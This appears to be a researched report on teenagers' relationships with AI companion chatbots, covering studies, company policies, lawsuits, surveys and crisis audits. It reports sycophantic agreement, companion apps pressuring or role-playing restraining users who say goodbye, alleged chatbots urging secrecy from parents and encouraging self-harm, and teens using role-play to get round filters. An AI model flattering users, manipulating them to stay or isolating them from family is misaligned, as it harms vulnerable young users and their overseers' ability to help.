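Perceived subjectivity is the impression that the chatbot is somebody. It comes from a persona, which is a stable name, personality and way of writing, and from apparent moods and preferences. Users write many of these personas for one another. A woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker dated a character that another user had based on a possessive man in a novel. She didn't know the book, and his behaviour surprised her.

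Small habits can make up much of a chatbot's persona. One Reddit poster wanted a familiar character back with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another felt, after a model update, that the character had died.

Some teenagers became attached to a chatbot even though they knew it was a machine. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Reminding teenagers that a chatbot isn't real may not change what they feel, just as people cry at films they know are fiction.

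De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that relationships with AI companions are attachments in the sense psychologists use for the bond between a child and a parent. People try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, go to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

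Many teenagers confide in general assistants, not only in companion apps such as Replika. Replika's users are unusual because about half of them have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). What is true of them may not be true of a boy who sometimes asks ChatGPT about his parents' divorce.

### Relational and transparent styles

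The way a chatbot talks also affects how human it seems. Kim, Xie and Yang (*I am here for you*, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 284 American parent-child pairs, in which the children were aged 11 to 15. Parents and children separately read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, a group had ignored the student's ideas for a project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how that felt.

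In the relational version, the chatbot told the student that it cared and was "always here to listen to you, anytime". When the student decided to speak up, it replied that it was proud and had the student's back. In the transparent version, the chatbot said that AI doesn't experience feelings and that many students felt the same way, and it referred to research on teamwork. It called the decision to speak up "thoughtful".

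The children rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The relational chatbot scored higher on every measure, with the widest gap on emotional closeness. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful. That conclusion is shaky because the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was wider than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant.

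The children also said which chatbot they would choose for themselves, and the parents said which they would choose for their child. Leaving out those who wanted neither or weren't sure, 67% of children and 53% of parents picked the relational chatbot, while 14% of children and 29% of parents picked the transparent one. The rest liked both equally.

Parents were more cautious than their children, but more than half of them still chose the chatbot that claimed to care. This is surprising given that only 18% of parents in the Pew survey were comfortable with a chatbot giving their teenager emotional support. Parents may object to the idea in general but not to a kind conversation about a group project.

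Children who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, than the other children. They also reported more stress and anxiety than children who preferred the transparent chatbot, and had weaker friendships than children who liked both equally. Kim and colleagues describe the children who preferred the relational chatbot as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but on average they were fairly ordinary, with a mean anxiety score of 51 on a scale where 50 is the norm. The children who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, with a mean of 45, and there were only about 35 of them.

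None of the participants chatted with either chatbot. Reading a stranger's conversation can show which style appeals to a child at first, but not whether the child would become attached to the chatbot over several months. The transparent chatbot was also stiffer, referring to "students your age" where the relational one spoke as a friend, so the children may have disliked its stiffness more than its honesty. The experiment did not include a warm chatbot that plainly stated it was a machine, which would have separated the effects of stiffness and honesty.

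A companion's honesty about being an AI may also be harder to accept once a relationship has formed. One man told Chen and Hiniker that it felt "really bad" when his companion reminded him mid-conversation that she was an AI.

### Agreement and confiding without risk

Chatbots often take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged every writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

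In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that had been set up either to agree with them or not to. Those with the agreeable chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about a row with her best friend, its agreement can make her think worse of her friend and see the chatbot as better company.

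Confiding in a chatbot is also easy. It has no troubles of its own unless its persona includes them, so the user doesn't have to ask about its day or worry about being a burden. Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed kept their problems from friends and family for fear of boring them or bringing them down.

A man from rural Brazil told his human girlfriend a secret, and it spread from friend to friend until his whole circle knew. He didn't have this problem with his AI companion. The company had his secrets, but he reasoned that he was nobody to a big company. Such gossip is unpleasant, but it is one way parents learn about their children's troubles, and they can't learn this way from a confidant that never repeats anything.

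### How chatbots respond when users say goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so companies gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies by hand.

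The share of replies that put emotional pressure on the user was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies.

The researchers sorted the pressure into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- implying that the companion would be hurt
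- pressing the user with questions
- hinting at something the user would miss
- role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's wrist
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye

Complaints about leaving too soon were the most common, at about a third of these replies. A human friend might well ask "You're leaving already?", so the 37.4% includes some fairly ordinary remarks. Replies that tried to restrain the user from leaving are harder to excuse, and they made up about 5% of all replies from the five apps. The audit doesn't prove that the companies wanted such replies, since a language model playing a clingy character could produce them without being told to. But Flourish's result suggests a company can avoid them.

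In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. When Jessie replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. When she pleaded that she existed solely for them and needed them, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed 42 seconds.

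Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, even when Jessie had role-played grabbing them by the arm.

An extra minute or so is not much, and most users never trigger these replies. Across three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye. But the most effective tactic, promising one more thing, was also among the least resented. In a separate experiment with 1,137 adults, it made people no more likely than a neutral reply did to want to quit the app or warn others about it. Clingy and coercive replies made both more likely. Customer complaints may therefore get rid of the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one in place.

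All these experiments involved adults who barely knew the chatbot, so guilt probably has a stronger effect in long relationships than they measured. In a post studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, a user described a character that seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away for a while. De Freitas suggests that such displays appeal to people's urge to look after others as well as their need for comfort. Leaving then means both giving up a source of support and abandoning someone who seems to need help. He expects adolescents to be especially susceptible but has not tested this.

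### Which adults could find out or step in

The table compares a chatbot with four other confidants, showing which adults could learn of the relationship, meet the other party or step in. It gives only the typical arrangement because the rules on what helplines and therapists keep private differ from place to place.

| Confidant | Who could learn of it | Who could meet the other party | Who could step in |
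|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Anyone who finds it | Nobody, because there is no other party | A parent who has read it |
| Helpline | The person who answers, and parents if the teenager tells them | Usually nobody at home | The person who answers, especially in an emergency |
| Therapist | Usually the parents, who often arrange and pay for it | Usually the parents | The therapist and the parents |
| Boyfriend or girlfriend | Friends, siblings, teachers and both families | All of them | All of them, in different ways |
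| Chatbot | Anyone who reads the messages, and the company | Nobody in quite the same form | A parent who knows about it, and the company |

A chatbot is roughly as private as a diary, but it replies. It is less private than a phone call, which leaves no transcript. A teenager can also contact a helpline in the middle of the night without a parent knowing, but the reply comes from an adult who can recognise danger and act on it. There may be no person following a chatbot conversation, and any response to danger depends on the company's systems.

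A mother who wants to meet her daughter's AI companion can open the same app and talk to the same character for an hour, and she may learn something useful about how it behaves. But her daughter's version has months of shared history and has adapted to the way her daughter talks. The mother would have to read the messages to find out what that version is like.

Young people can choose to let their families know about these relationships. The family of one 20-year-old autistic man interviewed by Chen and Hiniker tells him to use Kindroid, a companion app, when he is having a meltdown. He goes to his room, talks to his AI boyfriends and comes back calmer about 20 minutes later. But he lies about it to his artist friends, who strongly oppose AI. Several other interviewees also felt ashamed, and one thought the worst part was that he couldn't tell anyone. Mockery may therefore push a teenager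 from not mentioning a chatbot to actively hiding it, and the Dutch research linked hiding it to later trouble.

### Rehearsal or replacement

Some parents and experts think that chatbots can prepare teenagers for human intimacy rather than replace it. Those quoted in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) who accepted romantic role-play did so only if it was age-appropriate and kept within limits. They thought teenagers could practise emotionally charged conversations without embarrassing themselves or hurting anyone. Some parents considered role-play safer than real-world experiments because it carries no risk of pregnancy or disease.

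Some teenagers on Reddit say chatbots have helped them socially. One practised romantic conversations on Character.AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another worked out on Replika what they did and did not want from a relationship. A third tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Others describe the opposite, including one who wrote that a chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

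The young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study were similarly divided. The woman with the maths exam called her romance "a trial run". Her companion had told her that she was funny and should just go and talk to people, and she made many friends at college. She ended the romance because it lacked depth and she wanted to do things together in person. But one man came to want a human partner who was "a little more obedient", and another woman lost interest in talking to her boyfriend. Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of them went back.

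A chatbot can help a teenager practise putting feelings into words, which is what the teenager with the crush needed. It is much worse practice for dealing with another person's wishes, because an agreeable chatbot will usually give in. One woman confessed her love to a chatbot, which told her to love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days until it agreed to be her boyfriend. Someone could wrongly learn from this to keep asking after a refusal.

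Teenagers on Reddit described chatbot characters that carried on with sexual role-play after being told to stop, or after the user had said they were under age. Company rules on romance are meant to prevent some of this, but these posts show that the safeguards did not always work.

Teenagers also need people with whom they can use what they practice with a chatbot. The woman who went to college had new classmates to approach, but a lonely 14-year-old may have nobody. Kim and colleagues' results partly suggest that the children drawn to the relational style are also those with the weakest friendships. If so, chatbots may appeal most to the teenagers with the fewest chances to apply what they learn.

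The same person can also use a chatbot both to practice for human relationships and to replace them. A 21-year-old woman whose family tended to lash out when frustrated told Chen and Hiniker that her chatbot had taught her to pause and name her feelings. She said she had become more patient with other people, but after so much comfort from the chatbot, she found it harder to comfort anyone else.

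## What companies decide, and the lawsuits over it

The company behind an AI companion decides who may use it, which characters exist, whether they may be romantic, when a relationship ends and what happens to the conversations. Parents make some similar decisions about a daughter's boyfriend, such as whether he may stay late. But a company can also change a companion's personality or withdraw it from every user in the country on the same day, and parents have no comparable power over a boyfriend.

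### Who may join

Companies set a minimum age and then decide what the minors they admit may do. The table shows the restrictions JCOTS described in August 2026 and the age limit for Replika, taken from the terms of its maker, Luka.

| Service | Minimum age in the United States | Restrictions for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 13 | No open-ended chat, and a separate, more cautious model |
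| ChatGPT | 13 | A restricted version for users whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18 |
| Gemini | 13, or younger if a parent turns it on | No simulated intimacy and no acting as a companion |
| Meta's AI characters | 13 | No encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating, and parents can block characters |
| Snapchat's My AI | 13 | Parents can turn it off |
| Replika | 18 | Minors may not join |

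Google also bars Gemini from telling minors that it has personal needs, which would rule out the kind of pleading that kept adults talking to the companion Jessie. But companies adopted these safeguards voluntarily, and according to JCOTS, they often change their terms and do not always keep their commitments.

Parents can forbid their children to use a chatbot that its maker allows, but they can't override the maker's age limit. One 20-year-old autistic man's family tells him to talk to his AI boyfriends during meltdowns. A 16-year-old who relied on Character.AI in the same way would have lost open-ended chat in November 2025, even if his parents wanted him to keep it.

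### Which characters exist

Character.AI's users create its characters, and the company decides which ones to remove. Kentucky, which is suing the company, alleges that some characters imitated figures from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Those programmes are for children far below Character.AI's minimum age of 13. The state also alleges that characters that claimed to be psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice.

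Parents can't choose which characters a service offers, just as they never controlled which other teenagers existed. But they could usually find out who a new friend was, while on a service where anyone can publish a character, its name may reveal very little about how it behaves. Character.AI took down Disney's characters in 2025 after Disney demanded their removal, but a parent could only report a character and hope that the company agreed.

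### Whether romance is allowed

Meta's chatbots appear in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and some of them play characters. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not descriptions of sexual acts. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, so it did not show that the chatbots often spoke to children this way.

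Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were errors and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and it limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. By August, according to JCOTS, it had announced settings that let parents turn off the characters, block particular ones and see what topics their teenagers discussed.

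Many parents would have refused what Meta's document allowed, but they could not object because they had never seen the rule. Parents who disapprove of how a boyfriend's family runs its house can at least find out what happens there. Reuters got the rule changed within days, which suggests that Meta did not want to defend it in public.

Other companies have moved towards banning romance for minors. In October 2024, on the day a bereaved mother sued it, Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Since December 2025, OpenAI's published rules have required its models to avoid romantic role-play with users under 18. Parents can read those rules, unlike the Meta document, and most would probably agree with them. The minority who see age-appropriate role-play as safe practice for real relationships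 cannot opt out.

### When the relationship ends

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because the app did not check ages and exposed minors to unsuitable replies. Within days, users in many countries found that their companions no longer responded to erotic role-play, which Luka had advertised to paying customers. Some felt that their partner had suddenly turned cold, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

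In late March, after customers reacted angrily, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. An attempt to protect children had led the company to change adults' relationships with their companions all over the world. The Italian authority fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025 and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

OpenAI has also ended relationships by replacing a model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A teenager who had confided in GPT-4o could still use ChatGPT, but the new model might not sound like the same companion.

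On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision and said that complaints from users would not change it.

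Character.AI's main replacement for open-ended chat was Stories, a visual format in which users choose how the characters and the plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Teenagers can still spend an evening with a favourite hero, but they can no longer have the open conversations that let characters become confidants. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also lists a two-hour daily limit and restricted chat features for teenagers.

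There is little direct evidence of whether teenagers complied with the ban. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages, although child safety advocates praised the ban. While the change was under way, Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, warned that users entered their own dates of birth and could easily give false ones. The company had promised a new age-assurance system, so faking an age may since have become harder.

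Even the company might struggle to measure evasion. If a 15-year-old stops using her account, she may have given up chatbots, moved to PolyBuzz or opened a new Character.AI account claiming to be 19. All three would look the same in the records of her old account. State attorneys general counted more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors in November 2026, a year after the ban, but some of those accounts may be unused, and the count would miss minors who lied about their age.

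A new owner could also restore open-ended chat. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Anand's assurance that the decision would stand does not bind a buyer, and by December 2026 the company had a different chief executive.

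### What happens to the conversations

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the planned sale included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan because it offered those users no safeguards.

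Consumer groups had earlier tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It promised the tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). A teenager could easily have believed the chatbot's promise without reading the policy.

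Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November 2026, won the auction for Character.AI's platform. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies its backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors, which Character.AI named only after the judge insisted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. It said that users' chat histories would move with the platform so they could continue as before, but that the buyer would receive no accounts or data of users under 18. The sale needed approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

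This exclusion would protect teenagers whom Character.AI knows to be minors. It might not cover a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. It also might not cover an 18-year-old who confided in a character at 16, because the company's statement refers to the accounts of under-18 users, not to conversations users had while under 18.

Deleting a conversation may not remove it from a company's records. From May to September 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep many chats that its users had deleted. A teenager could therefore have hidden a chat from a parent by deleting it while OpenAI still had a copy.

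A company that holds a transcript may not know what is in it, because nobody there may ever read it. OpenAI says its software scans for severe distress. The lawsuits against chatbot companies are partly about what a company should do once its software has found signs of danger.

### Families in court

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had developed an emotional and sexual relationship with a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that the app had worsened his suicidal thoughts. She mainly claimed that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent, failed to warn of the dangers and misled consumers.

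By Garcia's account, his parents did much of what attentive parents would do. They noticed that he was withdrawing and that his schoolwork was suffering, took him to a therapist and restricted his access to his phone. His mother confiscated it days before he died, but he found it again. She alleges that his parents did not know about the relationship, so they could not tell the therapist about it.

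Character Technologies denied the allegations and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims over the app's design, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was deciding whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a legal case, not whether they were true.

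Garcia's case never reached trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. Other families can still cite the ruling, but it does not bind other courts, and no court decided whether the app had contributed to her son's death.

In one of the Texas cases, the parents of a 17-year-old with autism alleged that he complained to a Character.AI chatbot about limits on his screen time, and that it expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. They also alleged that chatbots had turned him against his family. If that happened, the chatbot undermined a household rule as his parents were trying to enforce it, besides keeping a secret from them.

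Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had been negligent, failed to warn users and broken the state's unfair competition law. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father later said that after Adam died, the family searched his phone expecting to find an explanation somewhere like Snapchat.

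The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the one who understood Adam and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his distress. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody stepped in. If the figure is right, OpenAI had information his parents would have needed to help him, but no arrangement for passing it on.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. It also noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. That rule formally let parents decide whether their teenager used ChatGPT, but a teenager could sign up without OpenAI asking a parent. When OpenAI filed its response, no court had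 tested the Raines' allegations at trial. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### States in court

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in a state court on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the family settlements. Bot Mutiny reports that the state brought five counts and is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. The state alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent.

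Character Technologies' bankruptcy would normally pause lawsuits against the company, but US law lets states continue suits that enforce consumer protection rules, although they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process. On 14 October 2026, dozens of attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case asking that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the notice reserved their right to object and was not a lawsuit.

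Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on the same day. Florida had become the first state to sue the company, in June. The eight states claim that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer.

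Arizona's suit makes the clearest allegation about parents. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with the chatbot and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bars companion chatbots from encouraging this kind of secrecy in minors (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

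The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and to award penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, though this demand has little to do with families. OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it wanted industry-wide rules.

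Bereaved families like Garcia and the Raines had to connect a product to a death, which is difficult when a teenager had other troubles. In a consumer protection case, a state mainly has to show that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. On that theory, a father who let his daughter use a chatbot because its maker falsely called it safe may have been wronged even if she came to no harm.

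States have succeeded with this approach against social media companies. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, as JCOTS notes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion and stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those cases concerned social media, so they do not show that OpenAI misled anyone about ChatGPT. But they make OpenAI more likely to settle, and if it does, the public may never learn whether a court would have believed the states' allegations.

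### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into AI companions on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they approve characters, test for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce age limits, use what people tell their chatbots and inform parents about risks.

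The FTC used its power to demand information for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. At the same pace, a report on AI companions would appear in 2029, when a 14-year-old who was using one in 2025 would be 18. The FTC can sue before then over what it learns, but this kind of inquiry doesn't require it to.

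### What parents still control

Parents own most of the phones, pay most of the bills and set the rules at home. They can ban a chatbot, cancel a subscription or insist that phones stay downstairs at night. A company can only offer a relationship to a teenager who has a device and time to use it, so on this view parents still have the final say. The argument is strong, particularly for younger teenagers, whose parents can still keep track of their devices.

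Schools, churches and sports clubs have also long decided whom teenagers meet and what they may do there. A headteacher can separate a couple who are disrupting a class, and no one concludes that families have lost control of their children's romantic lives. But a chatbot company is harder for parents to reach than a school. Parents can meet the headteacher, speak to other parents and vote for the school board, but most parents affected by Meta's standards did not know the standards existed.

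Parents' powers also depend on knowing which services their child uses. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025), Scott Kollins of the online safety company Aura says the company found children using 88 different AI platforms. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi points out in the same article that parental controls generally work only if a teenager has their own account. Parents' settings may not apply to a teenager who uses a chatbot without logging in, although parents can still ask about it.

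Garcia's account shows the limits of parents' power. She took her son's phone away, but a parent who takes a phone does not learn what is on it or why a child wants it back so badly. Parents can still remove a device, but companies can now shape the AI companion, and they hold a record of the relationship that parents may never see.

Guidance is the easiest power for parents to keep, but chatbots may compete with them even there. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, told Chatterjee that her youngest son had been asking the chatbot in his Bible app about sin. She would have liked him to bring those questions to her. Once she knew about the conversations, she could still talk to him about right and wrong.

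## What research shows about harm and benefit

AI companions could harm teenagers in at least four ways. A chatbot may send a 13-year-old sexual or otherwise unsuitable messages. A teenager may become emotionally dependent on it, struggle to stop using it, and lose sleep, friends or time for schoolwork as a result. She may spend time with it or confide in it instead of turning to people (social displacement). It may also fail in a crisis, for example by missing a hint that a teenager is thinking of suicide.

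A teenager can experience one of these harms without the others. A boy might get an obscene message from a character, laugh and never open the app again, while a girl whose companion is always polite might gradually stop seeing her friends. Researchers also study these harms differently. They mostly learn about unsuitable content by asking teenagers and about crises by posing as teenagers. They study dependence and displacement by following users, usually adults, over time.

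### What teenagers report

For a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Adolescence*, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin of the Cyberbullying Research Center asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe experience with chatbots. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% of the teenagers had used a chatbot, and 47.1% had had at least one of the 13 experiences. The 11.4% in the title includes teenagers who use chatbots "nearly every day", and only about one in 20 use them daily.

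The university describes the 47.1% as a share of users in one place and as a share of all the teenagers in another. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, which is more plausible because teenagers who have never used a chatbot would have little to report. If that is right, about 28% of all the teenagers had at least one of these experiences.

The table shows eight of the experiences, with figures from the university, Gallagher, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on teenagers.

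| What the chatbot did | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| Made them feel manipulated or pressured | 23.1% |
| Encouraged something unethical or illegal | 18.7% |
| Shared false information about them | 17% |
| Encouraged self-harm | 14.7% |
| Encouraged suicidal thoughts | 13.0% |
| Was dishonest | 12.1% |
| Was biased | 9% |

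Some teenagers also said that chatbots had drawn them into inappropriate conversations or pressed them to reveal secrets. Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers, including encouragement to harm themselves. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and white teenagers generally reported more than other groups. Heterosexual teenagers also reported more, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risks online.

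The survey is large, but its figures for personal use are much higher than those from other surveys. Of the users, 60.1% had turned to a chatbot for friendship and 49.2% for emotional or mental health support. That is about 36% and 30% of all the teenagers surveyed. By comparison, 9% in Robb and Mann's survey had an AI companion as a friend, and 12% in Pew's had used a chatbot for emotional support. The questions may have been broader, or the teenagers who answered may have been unusually keen users. Some may also have ticked boxes carelessly or as a joke.

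Joke answers would distort the figures most for the rarest and gravest harms. If, for illustration, 5% of users said yes to everything, the true share whom a chatbot had encouraged towards suicidal thoughts would be (13.0 − 5) ÷ 95, or about 8.4%, roughly a third lower than the reported 13.0%. The share who received uncomfortable requests for information would fall only from 32.3% to 28.7%. Other errors push the figures down, because some teenagers are too embarrassed to admit an experience and others don't recognise manipulation.

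Survey answers also leave out what led up to the message. If a teenager is writing a crime story with a chatbot and its character suggests robbing a bank, she could report that as encouragement to do something illegal. Gallagher points out that some teenagers deliberately use role-play to get round safety filters. A parent might worry about such role-play too, but it is different from a chatbot bringing up crime or sex with a child who wanted help with French.

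Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* describes what young Americans typed to chatbots on their own devices. The researchers found violent and sexual role-play, and fairly few requests for help with emotional or behavioural problems. They suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. The sample was not representative and the researchers did not measure what happened to the young people afterwards, so the study shows that such conversations take place but not whether they cause harm.

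### Chatbots in a crisis

Researchers can't watch a teenager and wait for a crisis, so most of what is known comes from audits, in which adults pose as teenagers and record the chatbot's replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an audit of ChatGPT in August 2025. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, the group used the profile of a fictional 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm, and 44% of the replies were harmful, including one that contained a suicide plan.

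The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports a higher figure for the same audit, with more than half of 1,200 prompts producing harmful content. The figures may differ because the higher one also covers disordered eating and drug use, while the 44% seems to come from the self-harm profile.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT several times since the audit. It replaced the main model in the same month and now gives a restricted version to users its software judges to be under 18. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released an update in October 2025 to stop risky conversations from escalating, though early independent analyses still found risks. The audit is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to release in mid-2025, but weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a 13-year-old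 now.

Other tests have had more mixed results. When testers hinted at suicide over several messages, as teenagers often do, most chatbots offered details of crisis services. Newer models respond much better to direct statements such as "I want to end it". But a bored or frightened 15-year-old may never make such a direct statement, and Nagata and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots often failed to recognise references to suicide.

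A single bad reply in an audit proves that a chatbot can give one. But audits can't show how often real teenagers get such replies, because the testers choose what to ask and may keep pressing until the chatbot fails. Audits can also make a chatbot look safer than it is, because a test usually takes minutes, while some of the teenagers whose families have sued had talked to a chatbot for months before they died.

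The lawsuits and published case reports can't fill this gap. Diel and colleagues, who reviewed 119 articles on harm, note that such cases don't represent a wider population or establish causes. A case can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for, such as a warning that a company's software detected but no person acted on, but not how many teenagers in the same position got a helpful reply.

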